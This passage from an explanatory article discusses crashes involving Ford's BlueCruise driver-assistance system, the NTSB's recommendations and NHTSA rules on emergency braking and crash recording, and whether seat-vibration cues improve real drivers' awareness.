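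KTVZ quotes Ford's response that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", which is compatible with the NTSB's conclusions. A Level 2 system can miss a stopped car even when every part works as designed, because its design leaves some hazards to the driver. In that case, there is no fault for the car to report.

### What regulators have done since

In its final report of March 2026, the NTSB asked the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away from the road and phones held between the driver's eyes and the road. It also wants Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The NTSB can only recommend such changes. According to Shepardson, NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and already had three investigations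 into BlueCruise under way.

A 2024 NHTSA rule may do more to reduce unannounced failures. From September 2029, automatic emergency braking in most new cars will have to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, it will have to brake, but the rule sets no minimum amount of braking.

Even late braking could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began to brake hard about 45 metres away. Based on an earlier study of crash data, this drop in speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. A car that can detect a stopped vehicle well enough to brake can also give a cue, but the driver needs the cue much less if the car can brake by itself.

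Nobody knows how often Level 2 cars miss hazards, so nobody can say whether cues would be missing in 1% of dangerous situations or in 30%. One reason is that American rules don't require the cars to record what the automation detected or signalled. The San Antonio car's main automation module recorded nothing about the crash, so investigators couldn't tell whether the car had given a collision warning. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require cars to record driver alerts and system faults, and to notify their manufacturers of serious crashes.

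### Comparison with real drivers

Supporters of informing cues can reasonably reply that drivers already look away without cues, so drivers who have cues should be compared with real drivers who lack them, not with perfectly attentive ones. None of the four drivers had a vibrating seat, and none responded to the hazard. A seat that gave no cue could hardly have made these crashes worse. If it had made the drivers more aware of traffic earlier in the trip, it might have helped them on other occasions.

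This changes the break-even point considerably. Suppose a real driver without cues, after months of uneventful trips, looks up less often than Pandey's participants did and identifies only 40% of events instead of 65%. If a driver with cues still identifies 87% of events that come with a cue and 20% of those that don't, cues raise average awareness as long as fewer than about 70% of events lack one.

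But crash investigations are a biased sample of real drivers, because they don't usually include drivers who look up in time. Most of the drivers in Wang and Zhou's recordings apparently took over without a request. If a vibrating seat led such drivers to look up less, some takeovers that now happen in time would come too late. Recordings of the same drivers before and after they get informing cues could show how much less they watch the road, which matters more than how much they already look away.
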